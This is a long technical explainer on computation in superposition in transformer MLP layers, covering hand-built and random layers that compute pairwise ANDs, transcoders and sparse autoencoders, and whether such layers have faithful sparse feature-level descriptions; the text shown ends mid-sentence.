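# Computation in superposition and whether MLP layers have a sparse feature-level description

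## What it means for an MLP layer to compute more functions than it has neurons

Computation in superposition means that one layer of a neural network computes more functions of its input than it has neurons. Each neuron takes part in many functions, and each function uses many neurons. This works only if few properties of the input are present at once. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes how networks store information in this shared form as fairly well understood, but not how they compute with it. This matters because the field's main tools rewrite a layer as a long list of separate features, and it isn't obvious that a layer whose neurons are shared among so many functions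 can be rewritten that way without loss.

### The layer as a formula

The layers in question belong to transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer turns each word or word fragment of a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Attention layers move information between the words; multilayer perceptron layers, or MLP layers, transform the vector at each word separately. An MLP layer with $d$ neurons computes

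$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + w_{\text{bias}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,a(x).$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ has one row of weights for each neuron, and $w_{\text{bias}}$ has one constant for each neuron. Each entry of $a(x)$ is the activation of one neuron. To compute it, the layer adds the neuron's constant to a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is the only nonlinear step in the layer, which could only scale and add without it.

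One neuron is enough for a logical AND. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

A neuron can compute the AND of two binary inputs as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The sum is $-1$ when both inputs are off, 0 when one is on and 1 when both are on. ReLU turns the $-1$ into 0, so the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are on. A layer that uses one neuron for each pair of $m$ inputs needs $m(m-1)/2$ neurons, which is 499,500 for a thousand inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that makes all these ANDs readable with far fewer neurons, provided that few inputs are on at once.

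Most of the theory assumes ReLU neurons, but many current language models use gated neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies such models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A gated neuron computes $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two separate weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. At high activations, this is roughly the product of $g$ and $u$. The product of two yes/no values is their AND, so a gated neuron is at least as well suited to computing ANDs as a ReLU neuron, but theorems about ReLU layers don't automatically apply to gated ones.

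### Storing more features than there are dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In most of the theory it is a yes/no variable $f_k(x)$, equal to 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. The usual working assumption is that the network gives each of its $m$ features a direction $\phi_k$ in the space of activations, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

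$$a(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi_k f_k(x).$$

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions. It has room for many more nearly perpendicular ones, and superposition is the use of that extra room to store more features than there are dimensions. The price is interference. Suppose each direction has length 1, and take the weighted sum of the activations whose weights are $\phi_k$:

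$$\phi_k \cdot a(x) = f_k(x) + \sum_{j \neq k} (\phi_k \cdot \phi_j)\, f_j(x).$$

The first term is the value we want. The rest is the error that other active features contribute through their overlap with $\phi_k$. If no overlap exceeds 0.1 and at most three features are active, the reading for an absent feature is off by at most 0.3, so it is still easy to distinguish from the reading for a present one. With forty features active, the error could reach 4, which would make the reading useless. This is why sparsity matters, and we measure it by $s$, the largest number of features active on any one input.

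In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. The code stores $h = f_1 - f_2$, so the features point in opposite directions along one line, and two ReLUs recover them.

| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | stored number $h$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, read as $f_1$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$, read as $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
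| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, because the features cancel and both read as absent. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, this happens once in ten thousand inputs, and the ReLU reading captures about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear reading of $h$ captures at most half, however rare the features are, because it cannot discard the interference. So whether two features fit in one dimension depends on how they are read as well as how they are stored.

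Networks can learn such arrangements through training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress features through a bottleneck and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when features were often active. When features were rarely active, the networks fit in more of them by using directions that were not perpendicular, beginning with pairs of opposites like the pair in the table.

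### From storing to computing

In all of this, the network only reproduces its inputs. Computing a new function of them, such as the AND of two features, requires passing the stored values through the layer's neurons, where other active features interfere. Computation in superposition means computing $m'$ nonlinear functions in this way with $d < m'$ neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also gave the first trained example. Their task was to compute the absolute value of each input feature, here a number between −1 and 1 that is usually zero. The absolute value has a simple recipe in ReLU neurons,

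$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

with one neuron for the positive side and one for the negative. Given 3 features and 6 neurons, a trained network found exactly this recipe. The researchers then trained networks with $m = 100$ features and $d = 40$ neurons. At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can serve 20 features. When features were often active, each neuron did work for one feature. When features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons and handled more features than it had neurons.

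In one recurring pattern the researchers found, a neuron takes in two features with unequal weights, for instance 2 for the first and −½ for the second, and its output weights reverse the proportions, with ½ for the first output and 2 for the second. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It sends 1 to the first output, which is correct, and 4 to the second, which is far too much. When only the second feature is active, with a value of −1, the activation is ½, and the neuron sends 1 to the second output, which is correct, and only ¼ to the first. Nearly all the interference is therefore from the first feature to the second output. A second neuron counteracts it by subtracting a large amount from the second output whenever the first feature is positive, and a final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

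The experiment is limited as evidence. The input was not in superposition, since each feature had its own input coordinate. The training objective also weighted feature $i$ by $0.8^i$, so an error on the fortieth feature counted for about one ten-thousandth of its full value, and training put little pressure on the network to compute all hundred functions. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce shared neurons that carry out a nonlinear task. Four years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote that there were still few toy models in which this arises through training rather than by hand design.

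Elhage and colleagues conjectured from these small networks that the networks used in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the imagined larger network, every feature would have its own neuron and there would be no interference.

### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

Deciding whether a layer has computed a function requires a criterion for when the function's value is available in the activations. Researchers commonly say that the value must be "linearly represented", but Hänni and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the phrase. Each uses a read-off vector $r_k$, a fixed set of weights that turns the activations into a single number.

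- A feature is *linearly separable* if some $r_k$ gives $r_k \cdot a(x) < r_k \cdot a(x')$ for every input $x$ without the feature and every input $x'$ with it. Only the order counts, and the gap between the two groups may be as small as one likes.
- A set of features is *ε-linearly represented* if each has a read-off vector with $|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon$ on every allowed input. The weighted sum may include a constant.
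- A set of features is *ReLU-linearly represented* if the readings, after a ReLU, are close to the true values on average: $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(R\,a(x)) \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$, where $F(x)$ lists all the feature values and $R$ stacks the read-off vectors.

The code with two features in one dimension shows how much these notions differ. If at most one feature is active at a time, $h$ is 0, 1 or −1. The first feature is separable, because 1 lies above both 0 and −1, and the pair is ReLU-linearly represented with no error. But for the first feature, the best weighted sum with a constant is $h/2 + 1/4$, which returns 3/4 when the correct value is 1, and 1/4 or −1/4 when it is 0. The error is 1/4 in each case, so the features are ε-linearly represented only for ε above 1/4.

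Hänni and colleagues build their theory on the ε-linear definition because features that satisfy it can serve as inputs to further computation, as the AND neuron above shows. Let $u = r_1 \cdot a(x) + r_2 \cdot a(x)$. Each readout is within ε of the true feature value, so $u$ is within 2ε of $f_1 + f_2$. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1)$ computes $f_1$ AND $f_2$ to within 2ε. The difference $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$ computes $f_1$ OR $f_2$ to within the same bound. With ε at 0.1, the AND output is at least 0.8 when the AND is true and at most 0.2 when it is false. This is accurate enough to use, though the doubling of the error becomes a problem over many layers.

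Separable features offer no such guarantee. Hänni and colleagues give the counterexample of a square of points $(x_1, x_2)$ with coordinates between −1 and 1, where the first feature is on when $x_1 > 0$ and the second when $x_2 > 0$. The AND of the two features is true at (0.001, 0.5) and false at (−0.001, 0.5), and we can choose such pairs to be as close together as we like. Because an MLP layer has finite weights, there is a limit to how fast its output can change, so it cannot go from near 0 to near 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. Therefore no MLP layer can compute the AND to within a small ε across the whole square.

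Their theorem claims something stronger, that no MLP layer makes the AND even separable, and on this exact square the claim fails. The smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is positive precisely when both features are on, and three ReLU neurons compute it:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The theorem does hold if the second feature also counts $x_2 = 0$ as on, because no continuous function can then rank every "on" point above every "off" point. In both versions, a feature without a clear gap between present and absent may be detectable but of little use to the next layer.

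### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

When features share neurons, a neuron examined by itself responds to many unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. As Shabalin and Piotrowski recount, the field reacted by replacing neurons with learned sparse dictionaries as its basic units of analysis. A sparse dictionary method rewrites a vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned list. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give formulas that fit both of the main variants:

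$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents, the learned units of the dictionary. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

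where the first term measures the error and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, so that few of them fire on any one input. The two variants differ in the target $y$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reproduce its own input, so $y = x$. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output, so $y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Transcoders are much wider than the layers they stand in for: those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

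Dunefsky and colleagues turned to transcoders because SAEs leave the MLP layer itself opaque. Suppose one SAE latent before the layer fires on Polish surnames, and switching it off also turns off some latent after the layer. This shows a link on that input, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the Polish one sometimes fires without effect, because the link runs through many neurons whose response depends on everything else in the input. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one in another layer is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, and this dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder latents did not appear to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of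 each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

### What would make a description faithful

A sparse feature-level description of a layer is a list of rules from input features to output features, few of which apply on any one input. A trained transcoder is one candidate for such a description. Each of its latents amounts to a rule: the encoder vector determines when the rule applies, and the decoder vector determines the output. For the absolute-value task, the obvious description has two rules per feature, "if $x_i$ is positive, output $x_i$" and "if $x_i$ is negative, output $-x_i$". With 100 features there are 200 rules, but only three apply to an input with three nonzero features.

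A description of a layer can give the right outputs and still be wrong about how the layer computes them. It is faithful only if it reaches those outputs by the same steps as the network, including on inputs it was not fitted to. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, for the error term in the training objective, which measures only whether the outputs agree. Shi and colleagues distinguish output agreement from faithfulness in their scale of claims about features. Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction while preserving the network's behaviour is one level, and correctly predicting the effects of changes that the account was not fitted to is a higher one.

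*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs without describing how the layer computes them. The layer computes absolute values exactly, with two ReLU neurons per feature, and a transcoder trained on ordinary data finds almost exactly those neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent that fires on that input and outputs the memorised answer, and the latents for the three features shifted so that they did not fire on it. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active latent, whereas computing the three absolute values separately uses three. The original layer has no special rule for that input, so the new latent describes a computation the layer does not perform.

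Olah offers this as a preliminary note and points out that the problem is limited, because a transcoder replaces one nonlinear step at a time and must match the network's true state after each, which leaves limited room for a different mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders have more room because their latents jointly help predict the outputs of several later MLP layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with known Boolean circuits, these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones and still match the behaviour.

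Do the MLP layers of trained networks compute more functions than they have neurons? If so, do these layers have a faithful, sparse feature-level description, and can a sparse dictionary method find it?

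## How one layer can compute all pairwise ANDs with few neurons

The best-understood example of computation in superposition is a layer that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. The task, which they call universal AND (U-AND), is to take $m$ yes/no features, at most $s$ of them on at once, and make the AND of every pair ε-linearly readable with as few ReLU neurons as possible. This means that each of the $m' = m(m-1)/2$ pairs needs a read-off vector that is accurate to within ε on every allowed input. A forum post from earlier in 2024, which their paper expands, first posed the problem.

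The size of ε matters because a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which needs no neurons, can already approximate each AND to within 1/4. Let $b_k$ be 1 if feature $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. The sum $(b_k + b_\ell)/2 - 1/4$ equals 3/4 when both features are on, 1/4 when one is on and −1/4 when neither is, so its error is always 1/4. No other sum of this kind does better. For any such sum, the values for "both on" and "neither on" have the same total as the values for "only $k$ on" and "only $\ell$ on", while the correct totals are 1 and 0. If all four errors were below 1/4, the first total would be above 1/2 and the second below 1/2, so they could not be equal.

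An error of 1/4 is also too large for later computations to use the readings. The crude readings for "1 AND 2" and "3 AND 4" sum to $(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4-1)/2$, which depends only on how many of the four features are on, so the information about how they are paired is lost. The neurons are useful only if they bring the error below 1/4.

### The construction

Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, with each input weight independently set to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so its activation is the number of its features that are on, minus one, with a floor at zero. The activation is positive exactly when at least two of its features are on.

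One such activation does not reveal which two features are on, but many of them together do. For a pair $(k, \ell)$, let $\Gamma(k,\ell)$ be the set of neurons that receive both features. A neuron belongs to this set with probability $p^2$, so the set has about $p^2 d$ members. The read-off vector for "$k$ AND $\ell$" gives each member the weight $1/|\Gamma(k,\ell)|$ and every other neuron the weight 0, so the reading is the average activation over the shared neurons. The activation of a shared neuron is

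$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k + b_\ell + T - 1),$$

where $T$ counts the other active features that it happens to receive. There are three cases.

- With both features on, the activation is $1 + T$. Up to $s-2$ other features are on, and each reaches the neuron with probability $p$, so the reading averages at most $1 + (s-2)p$.
- With one feature on, the bias cancels it and the activation is $T$. The reading averages at most $(s-1)p$ and should be 0.
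- With neither on, the activation is $T - 1$ or zero, whichever is larger. An error now requires two other active features to meet in the same neuron, and the reading averages roughly $s^2p^2/2$.

Errors can only increase the value read out for an AND, so the value for a true AND is never below 1, but the value for a false AND can be too high.

A small $p$ keeps interference low, but if $p$ falls below about $1/\sqrt{d}$, many pairs share no neurons, so their ANDs cannot be read out. Hänni and colleagues take $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which gives each pair about $\log^4 m$ shared neurons, enough that every such set is close to its average size with overwhelming probability. The one-on error is then of order $s^2\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ and the neither-on error of order $s^3\log^4 m/d$. For fixed $s$, a width of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore enough, so the number of neurons grows only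 as a power of $\log m$ while the number of functions grows as $m^2$.

### A worked example

For example, with $m = 1{,}000$ features, $d = 10{,}000$ neurons, $p = 0.05$ and $s = 3$, there are 499,500 pairs of features, or about 50 for every neuron. Each neuron receives about 50 features, and each pair shares about $0.05^2 \times 10{,}000 = 25$ neurons. With exactly three features on, the average readings are as follows.

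| State of the pair | Other features on | Activation of a shared neuron | Average reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both on | 1 | $1 + T$ | 1.05 | 1 |
| one on | 2 | $T$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| neither on | 3 | $\max(0, T-1)$ | 0.007 | 0 |

The last figure comes from the two cases in which the activation is positive. Exactly two of the three other features reach the neuron with probability $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0071$ and contribute 1. All three reach it with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$ and contribute 2. On average, then, the layer's errors are far below the 1/4 achievable without neurons.

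Errors can be much larger in the worst case. For a typical pair, the worst-overlapping of the other 998 features connects to about 6 of the pair's 25 shared neurons. When the two features with the most overlap are on, together with one member of the pair, the reading rises to about 0.45. Some pairs also share far fewer neurons. The number shared has a standard deviation of about 5, and the smallest among the 499,500 pairs is only five or six. For a pair that shares six, any other given feature has about a 0.2% chance of connecting to three or more of them, so about two of the other 998 features do. When those two and one member of the pair are on, the six activations sum to 6 and the reading is 1, the same as if both members of the pair were on.

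Such coincidences are very rare. If one member of a random pair is on, along with two other features chosen at random, the chance of a false reading of 1 or more is below one in a billion. But the ε-linear definition covers every allowed input, so this layer fails it for any useful ε.

Setting $p = 0.1$ improves the worst case but makes the average worse. A typical pair then has 100 shared neurons, and the pair with the fewest has about 57. The average reading becomes 1.10 with both features on and 0.20 with one on, but the highest false reading in the layer drops to just under 0.6, by a rough estimate. No false AND can then be mistaken for a true one, though the largest error is still above 1/4. The logarithms in the theorem also make the shared sets large enough for the worst pair to behave like the average one.

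In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of standard matters for a related problem. They store $m$ yes/no features in random directions of a $d$-dimensional vector. Each pair of features has its own threshold unit, so pairs share no neurons. The unit adds the readings of its two features and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the natural threshold is 3/2. For large $m$, when $s$ also grows but $\log s$ is negligible beside $\log m$, they derive the following widths $d$ for the stored vector.

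| Requirement | Bar at 3/2 | Bar in the best position |
|---|---|---|
| expected number of wrong outputs tends to 0 | $16\,s\log m$ | $4\,s\log m$ |
| every output is right, with probability tending to 1 | $8\,s\log m$ | $2\,s\log m$ |

The first requirement is harder because errors come in clusters. Each feature enters $m-1$ pairs, so a rare bad draw that distorts one feature badly produces many wrong outputs at once. This raises the expected number of errors without making failure common. Moving the threshold helps because pairs with one feature on far outnumber pairs with both on. There are therefore many more chances of a false alarm than of a miss, so a threshold close to 2 works better. Li and colleagues also show that when $\log s$ is comparable to $\log m$, all four widths are about $32\,s\log s$.

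### Two ways to describe the same layer

The U-AND layer can also be described neuron by neuron, without ANDs. Each neuron counts how many of its roughly 50 input features are on, beyond the first. In the worked example, a full description of this kind lists about 500,000 connections. A description in terms of ANDs lists the 25 neurons that carry each of 499,500 functions, which takes about 12.5 million entries, so it is about 25 times as long.

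An input with three features on activates about 72 neurons but makes only three ANDs true, so the neuron description has more items that apply at once. The 50 features that a neuron receives are also a random collection, so "at least two of these are on" is unlikely to correspond to any property that a person would name. Which description is better depends on how the rest of the network uses the layer's output. If later layers take particular ANDs as their inputs, the AND description explains what those layers do. If the network simply added up the neurons' activations and used the total, describing the layer in terms of pairs would be unnecessary. The layer's own weights don't determine which description is better, because the read-off vectors are not part of the layer.

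### Random, untrained layers do it too

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights from a normal distribution and no bias represents U-AND, at a width of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to powers of $\log m$. The result therefore doesn't depend on the 0/1 weights and tuned probability of the earlier construction. With random weights, only the read-off has to be designed.

The argument is easiest for a layer that squares its inputs in place of applying a ReLU. Let neuron $i$ have a random weight vector $w_i$, with independent standard normal entries, and activation $(w_i \cdot x)^2$. As the read-off weight for the pair $(k, \ell)$, take the product of the weights that features $k$ and $\ell$ have into that neuron, $(w_i\cdot\phi_k)(w_i\cdot\phi_\ell)$. For normal variables, the average of the resulting term has an exact formula:

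$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\phi_k)(w\cdot\phi_\ell)(w\cdot x)^2\big] = 2(\phi_k\cdot x)(\phi_\ell\cdot x) + (\phi_k\cdot\phi_\ell)\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the last term vanishes and $\phi_k\cdot x$ equals $b_k$, leaving $2b_kb_\ell$, twice the AND. Averaging over the $d$ neurons and halving therefore gives the AND plus a random error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 10,000 neurons and three active features, the typical error is between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on which features in the pair are active.

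For ReLU neurons, Hänni and colleagues keep only the sign of that product. With $w_{i,k}$ for the weight from feature $k$ to neuron $i$, the read-off weight is

$$r_i = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{i,k})\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{i,\ell}),$$

so a neuron counts positively if the two features push it in the same direction and negatively if they push it in opposite directions. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose first that feature $\ell$ is off. Its weight then has no effect on the neuron's activation, and the sign of that weight is as likely to be + as −, so the contributions cancel on average and the reading is near 0. The same holds if $k$ is off, or if both are.

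If both are on, the cancellation fails. Two weights with the same sign add up to a larger magnitude than two with opposite signs, which partly offset each other. A neuron's total input is as likely to be positive as negative, and the average output of a ReLU on such an input is half the input's average magnitude. Neurons with matching signs are therefore more active on average than neurons with opposite signs. The read-off takes the difference between the two groups, and $\eta$, which must be of order $\sqrt{s}/d$, scales that difference to 1.

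It remains to show that the random errors are small for all pairs and inputs at once. Each reading is a sum of $d$ independent terms, and the probability that such a sum is far from its average shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/m$. There are fewer than $m^2$ pairs and, for fixed $s$, on the order of $m^s$ inputs, so the probability that any reading has a large error is still negligible. A single random draw of the weights therefore works for every pair and every input.

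With 10,000 neurons and three active features, the sign read-off has a typical error of about 0.07, similar to that of the hand-built layer. The ReLU version has a weakness that the quadratic version avoids, which is that other active features reduce the difference between the two groups of neurons. A scale that gives 1 with three active features gives about 1.39 when only the pair is on. The full theorem therefore assumes that all inputs have roughly the same length, and the authors build a separate two-layer network that first brings inputs to a common length. They concede that, unlike the AND layer itself, they would not expect to find this component in a real network.

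A linear read-off can therefore recover every pairwise AND to within error ε even from an untrained layer, so a successful read-off from a trained layer does not by itself show that training taught the layer to compute that AND.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate, or at least its own perpendicular direction. In a transformer, an MLP layer would more plausibly receive features that are themselves in superposition, so that $x = \sum_k \phi_k b_k$. Hänni and colleagues give the input $d$ dimensions, the same as the number of neurons, and adapt their first construction by replacing the input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}\Phi^{T}$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions. Each neuron's weight vector is then the sum of the directions of the features assigned to it, and its input is

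$$\sum_{k \in N_i} \phi_k\cdot x - 1 = \Big(\sum_{k\in N_i} b_k - 1\Big) + \text{interference},$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those features. The bracket is what the neuron received before. The interference is new, and it comes from all of the roughly $pm$ features in $N_i$, including the ones that are off, since each of their directions overlaps a little with the active ones.

Interference limits how many features the layer can handle. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With $s$ features on, each direction in $N_i$ receives interference of about $\sqrt{s/d}$ with a random sign, and $pm$ such terms add up to about $\sqrt{spm/d}$. This sum must stay well below 1, the size of the signal. Since $p$ cannot go much below $1/\sqrt{d}$, $m$ can be at most about $d^{3/2}/s$. For fixed $s$, the layer needs about $m^{2/3}$ neurons.

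Better directions would not help much. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that when each read-off vector returns 1 for its own feature, its average squared overlap with the other features is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, which is close to $1/d$ when $m$ is much larger than $d$. Random directions almost reach this minimum, exceeding it by at most 0.05% in the seven random codes they measured.

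The paper on U-AND states the required width in more than one way, and the statements rest on different assumptions. (All of them ignore powers of $\log m$.)

- *About $m^{2/3}$.* The abstract gives this figure for a single layer with superposed inputs, and it agrees with the estimate above. It also applies when many layers follow one another. The AND layers then alternate with layers that clean up the accumulated error. For fixed $s$, such a layer can only repair errors below about $d^{1/4}/m^{1/2}$, while an AND layer produces errors of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the two fit together only if $m$ is at most about $d^{3/2}$.
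- *About $m^{1/2}$.* The theorem on superposed inputs gives this figure for one layer, with $s$ and ε fixed and with feature directions that the designer may choose.
- *Any fixed power of $d$ for $m$.* A corollary of the random-layer theorem allows this for one layer, when exactly $s$ features are on and $s$ is fixed.

The second figure has the weakest support in the text. The authors only sketch the proof, and the sketch uses the construction whose interference we have just estimated. With a million features, a width of $m^{1/2}$ means 1,000 neurons, and with three features on, the interference at each neuron would be about 10 against a signal of 1. The statement still holds for inputs with exactly $s$ features on, because the random layer achieves it without any neuron having to recover a clean count from the interference of thousands of inactive features. In the quadratic formula, superposition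 only makes $\phi_k\cdot x$ slightly off and $\phi_k\cdot\phi_\ell$ not quite zero. For fixed $s$, both errors are of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithms, as long as the number of random directions is a fixed power of $d$.

When very few features are active, the number of input features hardly constrains the width of a single layer. The $m^{2/3}$ figure matters when a later layer has to use the results for further computation.

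### Larger ANDs and small circuits

The original construction extends to ANDs of $n$ features. The bias changes from −1 to $-(n-1)$, so that a neuron responds only when at least $n$ of its features are on, and the read-off averages over the neurons that receive all $n$ features. There are about $p^n d$ such neurons, so $p$ must rise to about $1/d^{1/n}$, again up to logarithms, to ensure that there are some for every AND.

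With 10,000 neurons, 25 shared neurons for each triple require $p \approx 0.136$. The same layer then computes the ANDs of about 166 million triples, but with more interference. If two members of a triple are on along with one other feature, the reading averages 0.136, against 0.10 for the pairs in the earlier example. In general, when all but one of the $n$ features are on, the reading is off by $(s-n+1)p$ on average. Because $p$ scales as $1/d^{1/n}$, this error shrinks more slowly with width when $n$ is larger. Hänni and colleagues state a width of about $n/\varepsilon^2$ for these larger ANDs, but their recipe, taken literally, needs a width closer to $1/\varepsilon^n$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the recipe does work with a width that is a power of $\log m$.

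It is also possible to read larger ANDs from neurons with the original bias of −1, provided $p$ is large enough for triples to share neurons. Let $v_{k\ell}$ be the average activation over the neurons that receive $k$ and $\ell$, and $v_{k\ell j}$ the average over those that receive all three features. Apart from interference, each average equals the number of its features that are on, minus one, or zero. The combination

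$$v_{k\ell} + v_{kj} + v_{\ell j} - v_{k\ell j}$$

is then $3 - 2 = 1$ when all three are on, $1 - 1 = 0$ when two are on, and 0 otherwise, so it is the three-way AND.

ANDs matter so much here because every yes/no function of a few features is a weighted sum of them, together with single features and a constant. For two or three features $a$, $b$ and $c$, with products standing for ANDs, some examples are:

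$$a \text{ OR } b = a + b - ab, \qquad a \text{ XOR } b = a + b - 2ab,$$
$$\text{majority}(a,b,c) = ab + ac + bc - 2abc.$$

A read-off vector for such a function is the same weighted sum of the read-off vectors for its parts. A transformer adds each layer's output to its input, so the single features stay available alongside the layer's results. A layer that represents all ANDs up to a given size therefore also represents all small circuits, with no change to its weights.

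Hänni and colleagues turn this into a theorem about circuits of depth $L$, meaning $L$ successive rounds of two-input gates. An output of such a circuit depends on at most $2^L$ features. They use one block of neurons for each size of AND from 2 to $2^L$, placed side by side, so three rounds of gates need seven blocks. The theorem gives an error of about $m^{-1/3}$ and a total width of about $\sqrt{m}$, which relies on the same sketched result for superposed inputs. These two figures don't match, because an error of $1/\sqrt{d}$ is $m^{-1/3}$ at a width of $m^{2/3}$ but only $m^{-1/4}$ at a width of $\sqrt{m}$.

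The number of blocks grows exponentially with depth, and the error can grow even faster because the errors of all the terms add up. For example, the function "an odd number of these eight features are on" is a sum over every subset of the eight, with coefficients as large as 128 in magnitude. The magnitudes total 3,280, so if each term is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the sum is only guaranteed to be accurate to within $3{,}280\,\varepsilon$. A single layer is therefore practical only for shallow circuits, and deeper ones need several layers with error correction between them.

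### Limits of the results

Hänni and colleagues name several limits of their work. Their features are either on or off, and they consider it plausible that real networks also use features with several values or a continuous range. Every theorem assumes that few features are on at once. They leave open whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and they mention that networks might partly use denser codes in which features combine. They also chose the ε-linear standard for what counts as computed, and later evidence might favour a different one. They allow that their whole way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

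The results go further than the absolute-value experiment of Elhage and colleagues in one respect, because U-AND gives every pair equal importance. But as Shi and colleagues point out, proving that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them.

The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as $m$ grows without limit. They leave aside powers of $\log m$ that are enormous at realistic sizes. For the example with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the formula $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ with natural logarithms gives $p \approx 0.48$. At that value, the reading with one feature on would average 0.95, nearly as high as for a true AND. With ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant taken to be 1, the width formula $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ gives about 500 million neurons, a thousand times as many as one neuron per pair. Under the same assumptions, the formula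 first gives fewer than one neuron per pair at roughly 400,000 features.

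## How much can be computed, and for how many layers

The ANDs that one MLP layer makes readable are useful mainly as inputs to later layers, and each layer passes its errors on. Each AND can double the error of its inputs, so an error of 0.01 could reach 0.32 after five rounds of gates, which is worse than the error of 1/4 that a layer can achieve without any neurons. Sharing neurons also adds new interference in every layer. Hänni and colleagues note that the error in a plain stack of AND layers can grow exponentially with depth, so they put a second kind of layer between the AND layers to remove it.

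### A layer that removes errors

Errors can be removed because every feature's true value is 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.93 can safely be rounded to 1. Rounding $m$ features separately would take at least one neuron per feature, and the aim is to use far fewer, so the error-correcting layer instead rounds $d$ units that the features share.

The designer first gives each feature a codeword, which is a random set of about $\sqrt{d/s}$ units with a random sign, + or −, for each unit. The layer then works in three steps:

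1. It reads each feature with the feature's existing read-off vector.
2. It multiplies the reading by the feature's signs and adds the results to the units in the codeword.
3. It rounds the total at each unit to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

The first two steps are linear, so one weight matrix carries out both, and the $m$ separate readings need no neurons of their own. The rounding uses a staircase function made of ReLUs. A single stair is

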